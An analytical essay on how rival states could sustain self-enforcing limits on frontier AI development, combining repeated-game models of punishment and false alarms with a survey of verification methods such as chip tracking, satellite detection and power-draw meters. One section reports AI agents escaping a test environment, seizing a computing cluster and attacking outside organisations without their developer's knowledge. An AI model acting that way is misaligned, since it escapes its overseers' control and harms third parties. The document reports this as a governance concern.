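# Self-enforcing restraint on AI development when rivals cannot observe each other well

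## The problem and the terms needed to follow it

A self-enforcing agreement is one that each party keeps because doing so is in its own interest, given how the others will respond to a breach. Economists developed much of the theory to explain cartels, whose members cannot sue one another for breaking a price deal, and scholars of arms control and environmental treaties also adopted it. The theory applies to artificial intelligence because several people now propose that rival states jointly hold back the most advanced AI development, and no higher authority could enforce that agreement.

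Suppose two states, A and B, have each promised not to train any AI model with more than a fixed amount of computing power, or "compute". In the second year, A's analysts notice new transmission lines and waste heat in satellite images of a site that B has not declared. They estimate that the site draws about 200 megawatts. That load could come from a smelter, a data centre that only runs existing models for customers, which the agreement allows, or a cluster training a new model far above the cap. B's foreign ministry says it is a smelter. A now has to decide whether to keep holding back its own laboratories.

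A has no outside authority it can rely on to enforce the agreement. The International Court of Justice hears a dispute between states only if both have consented, and the United States and China can each veto action by the UN Security Council, which could otherwise enforce a judgment. A treaty could provide for inspectors, who would help by supplying evidence, but A would still have to decide how to respond. The two sides don't have to like or trust each other. If B complies, it does so because it expects A's response to hurt it more than the secret training run would help it, and A complies for the same reason.

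Rivals have agreed to restrain themselves before. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, an economist's model of what a pause in frontier AI would need, Gan (2026) cites the American and Soviet limits on strategic arms and the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals. Gan notes that in both cases the parties could check compliance. It is much less clear how well states could check each other's AI development.

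### One round of the game

Gan's paper also supplies a convenient set of numbers. The first figure in each cell is A's payoff, the second B's.

| | B keeps the limit | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the limit** | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| **A races** | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

The 3.2 goes to a state that breaches in secret and gets no answer, the 0.6 to the state that went on waiting.

Gan calculates the four payoffs from assumed values. Survival is worth 1 to each country, and sole strategic control is worth another 4, which the two split evenly unless one advances while the other holds back. The chance of an AI catastrophe is 10% if both hold back, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Advancing subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and holding back subtracts 0.2. Each country therefore gets 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5 if both hold back and 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0 if both advance.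 If only one advances, it gets 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2 and the other gets 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6. Gan acknowledges that no evidence guides the values put on survival and control, so the table is a worked example and can't be used to infer what Washington or Beijing wants.

Two differences in the table do most of the work. The gain from restraint is what each side gets from a kept agreement over and above a race: 2.5 − 1.0 = 1.5. The temptation is what a state adds to its payoff by cheating on a rival that complies: 3.2 − 2.5 = 0.7. (Gan uses "breakout temptation" for something else, the logarithm of a ratio of payoffs, which comes to 0.383.)

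If the game is played only once, A does better by racing, whatever B does. If B keeps the limit, A gets 3.2 by racing and 2.5 by keeping it. If B races, A gets 1.0 by racing and 0.6 by keeping the limit. The same is true for B, so both race, and each gets 1.5 less than if both had kept the limit. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and a signed promise doesn't change it if breaking the promise has no consequences.

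Gan uses the numbers for one whole "review block", a single round of decisions at a public review date that then runs to a final outcome. Treating them as what each state collects in every period of a long relationship is an illustration that goes beyond Gan's use. It keeps the arithmetic simple but is unrealistic, because a catastrophe or a decisive lead cannot happen afresh every quarter.

### What repetition changes

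If the states meet again, a breach today can lower a state's payoff tomorrow. How much that loss matters to the state now depends on its discount factor, written δ, which is the weight from 0 to 1 that it gives to the next period's payoff relative to this one's. A patient government has a δ near 1, while one that expects to lose office soon, or thinks the contest may be over by next year, has a lower δ.

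The relationship must also have no known last period. Suppose both sides know that period 20 is the last. A breach in period 20 cannot be punished later, so both race then. Since both will race in period 20 regardless, restraint in period 19 earns nothing, so both race then too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier period, back to the first, but it cannot start without a known last period.

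The economist James Friedman gave the standard result for open-ended games in 1971, in *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames*. Let both states follow a trigger strategy, a rule to keep the limit until a stated signal appears and then to punish. In the simplest version each side sees any breach at once and without error, and the punishment phase, the period of suspended restraint, never ends. A state that keeps the limit for good collects

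2.5 + 2.5δ + 2.5δ² + … = 2.5 / (1 − δ).

A state that breaches collects 3.2 once and then the racing payoff of 1.0 in every later period:

3.2 + δ / (1 − δ).

Keeping the limit pays at least as well when the temptation is no larger than the discounted stream of lost gains, that is, when 0.7 ≤ 1.5 × δ / (1 − δ). Solving for δ gives

δ ≥ 0.7 / 2.2 ≈ 0.32.

That is a low bar. A government that discounts the future at 10% a year would have to enjoy its breach for about twelve years before the rival answered, for the weight on the next period to sink to 0.32. If the states could see each other perfectly, and if one period's cheating left no mark on the next period's table, restraint would be easy to sustain on these payoffs. (The second "if" is doubtful for AI, where a secret advance stays with the state that made it.)

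Both states need the same minimum discount factor only because the table treats them alike. Suppose instead that one state is ahead and would hold 60% of strategic control in an even contest, with the other holding 40%, and that restraint freezes those shares. Under Gan's formulas, the leader then needs a discount factor of only about 0.17, while the follower needs about 0.43. The follower has more to gain from a secret advance and less to protect, so a designer should expect it to lose its incentive for restraint first.

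Friedman's result is also limited because it shows only that restraint can be an equilibrium, a pattern from which neither side gains by departing alone. Racing for ever is an equilibrium too, and the result does not show that the two sides will reach the better one. Once a race has begun, racing gives each side 1.0 and waiting gives it 0.6, so neither would stop alone, which makes the threat to race more believable. It is harder to say whether the two sides might agree to call off the punishment.

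### What noise changes

A's satellite images are a case of imperfect monitoring, in which the parties see a noisy signal of what the others did and never the action itself. An alarm based on such a signal can go off when every party complied, which is a false alarm, or fail to go off when a party breached. The probability of a false alarm per period is p. The detection probability, q, is the chance per period that a real breach sets off the alarm, so a breach goes unnoticed with probability 1 − q.

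In an invented example, the states review the evidence every quarter, with p = 0.05 and q = 0.5. The likelihood ratio, q divided by p, is 10, so an alarm is ten times as likely after a breach as after compliance. The odds that B cheated also depend on what A believed beforehand. If A thought there was a 5% chance of B cheating, odds of 1 to 19, the alarm raises the odds to 10 to 19, or about 34%, so B has still probably complied. A breach has a 50% chance of going undetected in the first quarter, and about a 6% chance of going undetected for a full year if the checks are independent.

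Permanent punishment works poorly under these conditions. Two states that never cheat would have a 46% chance of at least one false alarm within three years, and under Friedman's rule the first one ends the agreement for good. False alarms also weaken the deterrent, because an honest state already runs a risk p of punishment and a breach raises that risk only by q − p, here 0.45. An alarm that goes off most of the time deters very little, even if it misses few real breaches. The classic treatment of the problem is Edward Green and Robert Porter's 1984 cartel model, which replaces the endless punishment with one of fixed length.

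Gan's game includes one of the two errors, since a secret advance may go undetected, but any finding is truthful and both sides see it. On the payoffs above, a 32% chance of catching the advance in time is enough to make it unprofitable. This is the same 0.7 / 2.2 as in the repeated game, because in both cases a loss of 2.2 must offset a gain of 0.7 after being weighted for delay or probability. The breacher's loss is certain but comes later in Friedman's setting, while in Gan's it comes promptly but only some of the time. A real monitoring system would also produce false alarms, which Gan's figure does not account for.

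Who holds the evidence also matters. A public signal is evidence that all parties see alike, such as a power meter that both governments read or a report from a joint inspectorate. A private signal is evidence that only one party holds, such as A's satellite images before A shares them. Suppose B really did build a smelter, and A, unconvinced, suspends the limit. B then sees A's laboratories training above the cap for no reason B can verify, which looks to B like the first breach. B retaliates, A takes the retaliation as confirmation that B was cheating, and each believes the other broke the limit first. A could show B the images, but that would reveal how much detail A's satellites can capture, and B might call them forgeries anyway. With a public signal, both sides at least know when the punishment started and therefore when it should end.

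### Where matters stood in November 2026

The United States and China hold talks on AI but have no agreement that limits its development. Their officials first met to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024, under the Biden administration. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports a new round of talks, held shortly before Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington in late September 2026. The summit produced two commitments: a continuing dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits, and a channel through which each government can alert the other to AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) compares the two governments' official texts. They nearly match, except that the White House wrote "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and promised the next exchange "by November 2026" where Beijing wrote "in November".

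Neither text settled what the channel is for. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would qualify. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA, the American state broadcaster, that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. By mid-November, public statements still did not say who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

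On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the dialogue to cover ways of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi then met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. Public reporting up to 24 November describes that meeting but no separate session of the dialogue. The only reported AI result was an agreement between the presidents to keep humans involved in major military decisions, which Bessent described to CNBC afterwards, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included the understanding, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military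 AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The understanding covers the use of AI, not its development, and does not yet give either side a signal that could trigger a response in the terms set out above.

Several people and groups called for more than this during 2026. Gan starts from two proposals to pace frontier development and from an objection to both, that a government that restrains its own industry may hand the lead to a foreign rival. One proposal is by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, and the other is by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In November, Representative Yassamin Ansari called for an urgent pause. Trump, by contrast, said after the September summit that the United States is "not going to be putting on brakes" because it leads China by "at least a year" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to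 set up AI safety channel*).

In Shenzhen, Trump called the technology "almost completely good", and the payoff table gives some idea of how much such beliefs matter. If the chance of catastrophe is set to zero in Gan's formulas, the gain from restraint drops from 1.5 to 0.6, the temptation doubles to 1.4, and the discount factor needed under perfect monitoring rises from 0.32 to 0.70. The remaining 0.6 is only the saved cost of development. A government that also sees no net saving in that cost gains nothing from mutual restraint, so no monitoring system or threat of punishment could make the agreement worth keeping.

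## Measuring how well rivals can see each other's AI development

The quarterly example above used invented numbers, a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 50% chance of catching a breach. No published research yet provides real figures for a whole agreement, though several studies measure or simulate parts of one. The research does show that a rival can see a large declared cluster fairly well, a smaller undeclared one poorly, and research on better algorithms hardly at all.

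*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) sorts ten ways of gathering evidence by whether they need the suspected state's help. A state can use five largely on its own: remote sensing (mostly by satellite), whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. Three are inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI developers. The other two, chips that report their location and chips that report forbidden use, require agreed rules on hardware.

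The table below groups the main kinds of evidence, along with the meters that later studies propose for declared sites. Published work seldom reports delays, so those in the last column are rough inferences from how each kind of evidence is produced.

| Evidence | What it can show | Innocent activity that looks the same | When it arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip production, sales and customs records | How many AI chips a country or company holds | Stockpiling, resale, growth in ordinary cloud services | Around delivery, before the chips can train anything |
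| Satellite images of buildings and cooling | A large data centre and its rough size | Data centres that serve customers; at smaller sizes, hospitals and hotels | During construction for a large new site, perhaps never for a small one |
| Electricity records | A large, steady load | Smelters, paper mills, cryptocurrency mines | Weeks after the site starts up |
| Meters at a declared site | Whether chips are training a model or running one | Permitted work with a similar rhythm | Seconds to a day |
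| Inspections | How many chips are present, and whether any have left | Repairs and upgrades | At the next visit |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Hidden sites, forbidden projects, intentions | Rumours, grudges, misunderstood projects | Unpredictable |
| Intelligence agencies | Any of the above | Military or commercial secrecy with no breach behind it | Unpredictable |

### Chips with an owner but no address

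Very few companies can make frontier AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out in *How to Catch a GPU* that TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that goes with them, and only ASML in the Netherlands builds the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, therefore advise governments to track chips from the factory rather than rely on finding secret data centres. They add that advances in distributed training will let many sites act as one, so a violator might not need a conspicuous building.

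Tracking from the factory works for chips that haven't been made yet. For those already sold, the best public figures come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that estimates the size of data centres from satellite images, permits and knowledge of how such sites are built. Koopmanschap and Barten use its data to show how much remains unknown. Of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million, or 78%, to the company that owns them. Another 1.12 million are listed under "China" with no company named, and 3.36 million belong to a mix of smaller known firms and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace much of this remainder, which would leave something like a million chips unaccounted for, enough in number for a hundred clusters of 10,000.

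Knowing who owns the chips doesn't reveal which buildings they are in. Epoch AI has identified facilities that house just 15% of the total, about 3 million chips. The share is low partly because it set out to catalogue the largest and most visible sites, and an intelligence agency would presumably do better. But Epoch AI warns, in a passage quoted in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, that many data centres under 100 megawatts escape news reports and databases and could add up to a significant amount of computing power. Epoch AI also says that even a perfect analysis of a building may not reveal who uses it.

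These figures measure how well outsiders can count chips, but they provide almost no evidence about cheating. Most of the untraced chips probably belong to companies that have never disclosed them. A state that treated every gap in the records as a hidden cluster would raise a false alarm as soon as the agreement began. The records are more useful for checking declarations. If China declared far fewer chips than the factories had shipped there, the United States could ask about that specific discrepancy.

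### The ten-megawatt line

Satellites find data centres mainly by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents (the computing power of 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips) draws about 10 megawatts and needs tall cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, but its building can fit on 2,000 square metres. In the United States only 3% of commercial buildings smaller than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so Koopmanschap and Barten argue that an array of them beside such a small building would stand out. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A site with 100 fits in a shipping container with ordinary air-conditioning units.

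Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellite detection is reliable above about 10 megawatts. The evidence for the exact figure is thin. It comes from one data-centre classifier that Joshua Clymer built in 2025, which found every facility in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it, at 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. Because the sample had nothing between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, the method's true limit could lie anywhere in that range. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the figure rests on a single open-research analysis and that intelligence agencies may have better tools. They also warn that deliberate concealment would make detection harder. In that case they would not rule out hidden clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the upper end would be difficult to hide.

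A blind spot below 10 megawatts matters more when the limit on training is lower. Koopmanschap and Barten collect four proposals that would forbid training above a total number of arithmetic operations, with ceilings from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷. If an H100 sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, roughly 40% of its rated peak, a cluster of 10,000 would pass the lowest ceiling in three days and a ceiling of 10²⁵ in a month, but would need almost eight years to pass the highest. Satellites could therefore support the loosest limit fairly well. But a cluster of 1,000, which the classifier would probably miss, could exceed the strictest limit in a month.

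Electricity records are of limited help in identifying data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, which is probably an undercount. The same steady load could come from a paper mill or one of the 137 cryptocurrency mines that the US government has identified. At 0.1 megawatts, there are millions of comparable customers. Power data are most useful when combined with images, because a building that looks ordinary from above may still draw an unusual amount of electricity.

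The 200-megawatt site in the opening example is twenty times the satellite detection limit, so A could easily find it but would struggle to tell what it is for.

### What a declared cluster lets a rival check

Once a state declares a site and admits equipment or inspectors, its rivals get much better evidence. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent layers of verification for projects that use thousands of chips over several months. Security features inside the chips could log what the chips run. Network taps could record the data passing between chips, and analogue sensors could measure physical quantities such as power use. The other three layers are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence. Baker and colleagues judge that a full version of any one layer could verify compliance by itself,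 and that several together would make up for one another's weaknesses.

That claim is about what states could eventually build. The layers inside or beside the chips offer the strongest evidence, but Baker and colleagues expect that a violator could get around them until substantial research is done. The layers that rely on people are simpler and have precedents, but their effectiveness is unclear because it depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are.

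Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, reach a similar view but give clearer timelines. They judge that rules on data-centre computation cannot be verified today but could be after five years of serious effort. New security features in chips would take several years, since manufacturers must design the chips and then replace much of the existing stock. Harack and colleagues think separate devices outside the chips might need as little as several months of focused work. Scher and Thiergart are more cautious about a related device, a secure processor fitted beside each AI chip, and allow up to two years to design and test it before installation. They say most of the mechanisms they survey need years of research before they can be used.

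All of these estimates count from the day governments commit themselves, and little suggests that they have done so. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, reported in 2026 that no AI verification technology was mature and that, by some optimistic counts, barely 50 people worldwide were working on the problem. Its cost figures cover only prototyping: hundreds of thousands of dollars for one advanced server, over $3 million for a full rack, and tens of millions for an ideal test cluster. The cost of a complete system is still unknown, but these prototyping costs are small compared with the price of the data centres it would monitor.

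Inspections are the main method that would not require a wait. Scher and Thiergart say that, if states let them in, inspectors could immediately start counting chips and installing cameras to ensure that none leave. Counting chips does not show what they compute, and Wasil and colleagues think inspectors would probably need activity logs from the hardware to catch a forbidden training run. Inspectors can, however, confirm that a machine is switched off, which Koopmanschap and Barten treat as the last resort that makes known sites controllable. States could therefore verify a complete shutdown well before they could verify a cap that lets some work continue.

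IFP expects that intelligence agencies would do much of the monitoring if two governments made a deal before the new devices were ready. Harack and colleagues doubt that agencies could do this alone. Spying and hacking can expose important facts but are unlikely to give a steady, detailed view of every computation in a rival's data centres.

### Research leaves few traces

An agreement that limits chips and training runs leaves out a third source of progress, finding ways to get more from the same computing power. Harack and colleagues focus on hardware because, as a physical asset, it is easier to control than data or algorithms. A new training method can start as an idea and a set of small experiments that, from outside, look the same as permitted research. A single improvement may make both a legal product cheaper to run and a forbidden model easier to train.

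The evidence that would reveal such progress mostly stays inside companies. IFP lists what outsiders would need to know, including how much of a model's improvement comes from better algorithms and how far AI systems are automating the research itself. Almost no law requires American developers to disclose this information, so they share most of it voluntarily and in part, or not at all. A rival government can watch whom laboratories hire and try to recruit insiders. Otherwise, it may learn of an advance only when the developer releases a stronger model, and it may not learn of it at all if the developer keeps that model for internal use.

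Hidden research also makes hidden clusters harder to find. IFP suggests that training efficiency may be improving at least tenfold a year. If that rate held, a model that needs 100,000 H100-equivalents today would need 10,000 next year and 1,000 the year after. The site would shrink from one that is hard to conceal to one that satellites would probably miss. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that, as the required computing power falls, searching for hidden capacity will fail before tracking new chips or monitoring known sites does.

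### False alarms get much less study

Researchers have written much more about how a violator might escape detection than about how an honest state might set off an alarm. Wasil and colleagues, for instance, describe each of their methods and give precedents and an example of evasion, but no error rate. They say that a sudden surge of chip imports beyond what a country's declared sites require would indicate non-compliance, but don't consider that an importer might be stockpiling ahead of new export controls. Koopmanschap and Barten report how many data centres the satellite classifier missed, but not how many ordinary buildings it flagged. Baker and colleagues include an appendix on acting on ambiguous findings, and Harack and colleagues ask how certain a verifier needs to be, but the summaries of both reports give no probabilities for missed violations or false alarms.

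Designers of verification methods understandably think first about catching violations. But the parties to an agreement that rests on retaliation also need to know the probability of a false alarm, because they cannot calculate a likelihood ratio from the detection probability alone.

Studies of power draw come closest to supplying both. A chip draws power differently when training a model than when running one for users, which is called inference. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) recorded 930 five-second power traces from a single Nvidia H200 chip. Their classifier separated training from inference and from non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models absent from its training data. But accuracy combines missed detections and false alarms, so the 97% figure gives neither the detection probability nor the false-alarm rate.

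Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, reports missed training and false alarms separately. Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current on one H200 GPU and trained a detector on permitted work so that it would flag anything else. The detector flagged at least 99.9% of five-second windows that contained training. It also wrongly flagged 0.6% of windows in which the GPU was generating text and 0.1% in which it was idle. When the detector ran continuously and sounded an alarm only after several suspicious windows close together, it caught all 188 hidden episodes of training, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

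One alarm is too few to establish a rate. With 95% confidence, the true frequency could be anywhere from one every hour and a half to one every two weeks. When Kimpson left idle time out of the recordings that define permitted work, the monitor stayed in alarm for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle. An inspector who forgot to record one permitted activity would make an honest operator look like a constant violator, though such an obvious failure would at least prompt someone to check the equipment.

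Because a meter on every chip would be hard to negotiate, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulate a single power meter for a whole facility. Large training runs alternate between heavy computation and communication about once a second, and the detector tracks that rhythm as it drifts. It catches at least 96% of undisguised training runs in five-minute observations, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. When runs are disguised using the most effective method tested, it still catches at least 87% over a full day, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per run.

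Those last two numbers give a likelihood ratio of 870, against 10 in the invented example. If A started with a 5% belief that B was training at the site, an alarm would raise it to about 98%, compared with 34% in the earlier example. But the 0.1% rate is a chosen setting, calibrated on a simulated data centre. The paper warns that the meter detects a regular cycle, not training itself, so other loads with a similar cycle also set it off. If such loads raised the real false-alarm rate to 2%, the same alarm would leave a 30% chance that B had complied. Watching for longer wouldn't necessarily help, because a load that is mistaken for training today will probably be mistaken for it tomorrow.

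The chance of a false alarm also grows with the number of sites. If ten honest facilities each have a 0.1% chance of a false alarm per day, and their errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a 91-day quarter is 60%. Keeping that chance to 5%, as in the earlier example, would require each facility to average no more than about one false alarm in 18,000 days. No published test is nearly long enough to demonstrate so low a rate. A meter's alarm is therefore better suited to starting an inspection than to ending an agreement, and the false-alarm rate that matters for the agreement is the rate that remains after inspection.

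### Breaches that the developer did not choose

The breaches discussed so far have been decisions by governments or companies, but events in 2026 showed that an AI developer may not know what its own systems have done. In July, according to IFP, unreleased OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment, took control of one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside organisations, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). Anthropic then searched for similar attacks by its models and found three. In August, OpenAI learned that one of its agents had intruded into an Australian government portal in June.

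No limit on AI development existed when these incidents occurred, but the seized cluster suggests how a government could breach one unknowingly. If agents can take over computing power without their developer's knowledge, they could also use it for undeclared work, and the government would then submit a false declaration in good faith. A rival that detected the work would have accurate evidence of a breach but would wrongly assume that the government intended it.

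Such an event really does exceed the limit, but it affects incentives much as a false alarm does, because a state that did its best to comply still faces punishment. More sensitive instruments reduce that risk only if they help the developer find and stop the problem first. When a rival uses them, they make the state more likely to be punished for something it did not choose to do.

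## Choosing the trigger and the length of the punishment

Economists studied how to act on uncertain evidence of cheating in cartels long before anyone proposed limits on AI. Cartel members agree to keep prices high, but each can earn more by secretly undercutting the others, and none can see what the others charge. Stigler (1964) argued in *A Theory of Oligopoly* that enforcing such a deal consists mainly of detecting departures from the agreed price.

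A secret discount is pointless unless it wins customers, so a firm can look for customers who leave it and turn up at a rival. But customers also switch for ordinary reasons, so the firm has to decide how much switching to attribute to chance. In Stigler's simplest rule, a firm suspects a rival if its own customer losses are one standard deviation above normal and the rival's share of those customers is also one standard deviation above normal. Both happen together about 10% of the time when nobody has cut prices. Stigler calculates that with ten firms, 100 buyers and a 90% chance that a buyer stays with its supplier, a price-cutter could raise its sales by about 50% without arousing suspicion under this rule. If the nine rivals pool their records, that falls to 28.9%.

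Longer observation also helps. *Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly* (2010) gives the example of a dice player who expects to lose 15 rounds in 50 but loses 20. With an honest die, the player would lose at least that many about 8% of the time. The chance of losing at least 40 rounds in 100 would be only 2%, and losing at least 400 in 1,000 would practically never happen.

Stigler also noted that a cartel with weak enforcement must set its price only a little above the competitive level, so that firms gain little by undercutting it. He thought collusion would be harder where firms have no clear joint policy to agree on, as with the direction of research. He expected a firm accused of cutting prices to deny it or blame a disobedient subordinate. A government could truthfully make the second excuse if its AI systems had seized computing power on their own.

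Stigler assumed that once firms suspected a rival of cheating, they would match its lower price, which would remove the reason for offering it in secret. He did not work out how long they should keep matching it, or what happens when the suspicion is wrong.

### Price wars without a cheat

In *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, Green and Porter (1984) answered both questions with a model in which firms choose how much to produce. A nineteenth-century American railway cartel, the Joint Executive Committee, prompted the work.

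1. The firms agree to produce less than they would in ordinary competition, which raises the market price.
2. Each firm sees its own output and the market price, but not what the others produce.
3. Demand rises and falls at random. A low price may mean that someone has overproduced, or only that buyers wanted less that month.
4. The firms fix a trigger price in advance. If the market price falls below it, they all return to competitive output for a set number of periods.
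5. When those periods are over, they go back to the agreed output, whether or not anyone has found a culprit.

No firm gains by overproducing if doing so makes a price war sufficiently more likely and the war lasts long enough. Every firm can work this out, so when the price collapses they all know that weak demand is to blame, but they start the price war anyway.

The threat of a price war deters overproduction only if the firms carry it out even after low prices that no firm caused, because they cannot tell those from low prices caused by overproduction. During a slump the firms would surely like to forgive one another, but if they always did, a firm could overproduce, push the price down, and let the others blame demand. Every firm would then overproduce. Once a price war starts, no firm gains by sitting it out alone, because producing at the competitive level is its best reply when the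 others do the same.

In an agreement on AI, the monitoring evidence corresponds to the market price, and the price war corresponds to a suspension, during which both states may train above the cap. The alarm that triggers a suspension has to be a public signal. The model also implies that a suspension does not prove bad faith. In a well-designed agreement, the prospect of suspension deters real breaches, so every suspension follows a false alarm.

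### What false alarms cost

Pearce, Abreu and Milgrom (1991) analysed repeated partnerships of this kind in *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships*, and their approach gives a short formula for the loss. Let racing be worth zero, so that mutual restraint is worth G in each period and a secret breach adds g. Call the present value of an agreement in force V, and let C be the amount by which a suspension reduces it. A state that complies expects

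V = G + δ(V − pC).

A state that breaches once and then returns to compliance expects

G + g + δ(V − qC).

Complying is at least as good if g ≤ δ(q − p)C. The suspension should cost no more than it has to, which means C = g / (δ(q − p)). Putting that into the first equation and multiplying V by 1 − δ, to turn it into an average per period, gives the best value that restraint can have:

v = G − g × p / (q − p) = G − g / (L − 1),

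where L is the likelihood ratio, q divided by p.

A breach raises the chance of a suspension by q − p, and the expected loss from that extra risk has to offset the temptation g. An honest state still faces a suspension with probability p in every period, so its expected loss per period is p / (q − p) times g. No shared punishment can avoid this loss, because it hurts both states and compensates neither. Punishing only one state might avoid some of it, provided the evidence shows which state to punish.

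The formula also shows that a low false-alarm rate can matter more than catching most breaches. The ten honest sites discussed earlier had a 60% chance of at least one false alarm in a quarter. Even if the meters never missed a breach, L would be only 1.67, and on Gan's payoffs false alarms would use up more than two-thirds of the gain from restraint. If a system caught just 5% of breaches but had a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, false alarms would use up only about 1% of the gain, provided the states could make the punishment severe enough.

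The formula no longer contains the discount factor. A patient state minds a future suspension more, so a shorter one will deter it, but deterrence still requires the same expected penalty, and honest states still bear the same share of it. Raising δ from 0.9 to 0.99, with p = 0.05 and q = 0.32, shortens the necessary suspension from 2.2 periods to 1.9 and leaves the value at 1.37. With noisy evidence, patience makes restraint possible in more cases, but only better evidence or a smaller temptation reduces the loss. Friedman's result, which made patience seem the main requirement, assumed perfect monitoring.

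### How long to suspend

A suspension of T periods delays the agreement, for a loss of V × (1 − δ^T). Setting this loss equal to C gives the shortest T that deters. The table uses G = 1.5 and g = 0.7 from Gan's payoffs, with a discount factor of 0.9. The detection probability is 0.32, which was just enough to deter in Gan's game without false alarms.

| False-alarm probability p | Likelihood ratio L | Best value of restraint | Periods of suspension needed | Whole periods, and the value then | Value if the first alarm ended the agreement for good |
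|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6.4 | 1.37 | 2.2 | 3 (1.34) | 1.03 |
| 0.10 | 3.2 | 1.18 | 3.4 | 4 (1.15) | 0.79 |
| 0.15 | 2.1 | 0.88 | 6.9 | 7 (0.88) | 0.64 |
| 0.20 | 1.6 | none | no length is enough | none | none |

Rounding the length of the punishment up to whole periods slightly reduces the states' payoffs. They could avoid this loss by suspending for two periods and holding a public draw with a one-in-four chance of a third.

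At p = 0.15 the agreement still keeps well over half its value, but two states that never cheat would spend about half their time racing. On average, they would keep to the limit for just under seven periods before a false alarm, then suspend it for seven. These figures hold only if the states can then return to the limit as if nothing had happened, which is doubtful if each has spent the suspension training larger models.

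Restraint fails once the probability of a false alarm, p, passes about 0.18. As false alarms become more frequent, a breach adds less to the risk of suspension, so deterring one requires a harsher suspension. But false alarms also make the agreement less valuable, so the states lose less in each period it is suspended. At p = 0.183, even a permanent suspension is barely enough to deter a breach. The agreement is still worth 0.57 per period at that point, but with slightly more noise its value drops to zero, because neither state has enough to lose to keep it from breaching. More patient states could tolerate more false alarms, but no amount of patience would raise the limit above about 22%.

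A designer who underestimates the false-alarm rate can lose the agreement well before that. Suppose the states believe p is 0.05 and choose a three-period suspension. If p is really 0.10, each state gains by cheating. A fourth period would have deterred them, and if the original estimate was right, it would have lowered the value only from 1.34 to 1.30. Since nobody has measured these rates for a whole agreement, a somewhat longer suspension protects against a wrong estimate with little loss of value.

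### Rare and severe, or frequent and mild

So far we have treated the alarm as either on or off, but most evidence comes in degrees, and someone has to decide how large an anomaly sets it off. Suppose the states read a noisy measure of activity that follows a bell curve, and that a breach shifts its average by 1.18 standard deviations. A trigger that goes off in 5% of honest periods then catches 32% of breaches, as in the first row of the table above.

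| False-alarm probability p | Detection probability q | Likelihood ratio L | Periods of suspension needed | Best value of restraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46% | 4.6 | 1.7 | 1.30 |
| 5% | 32% | 6.4 | 2.2 | 1.37 |
| 1% | 12.5% | 12.5 | 6.0 | 1.44 |
| 0.3% | 5.8% | 19.4 | 32 | 1.46 |

The most sensitive trigger catches the most breaches but produces the worst agreement. The strictest trigger misses 94% of breaches in any period, but the long suspension that follows when it is met still deters them. If the trigger were much stricter, even a permanent suspension would not deter them.

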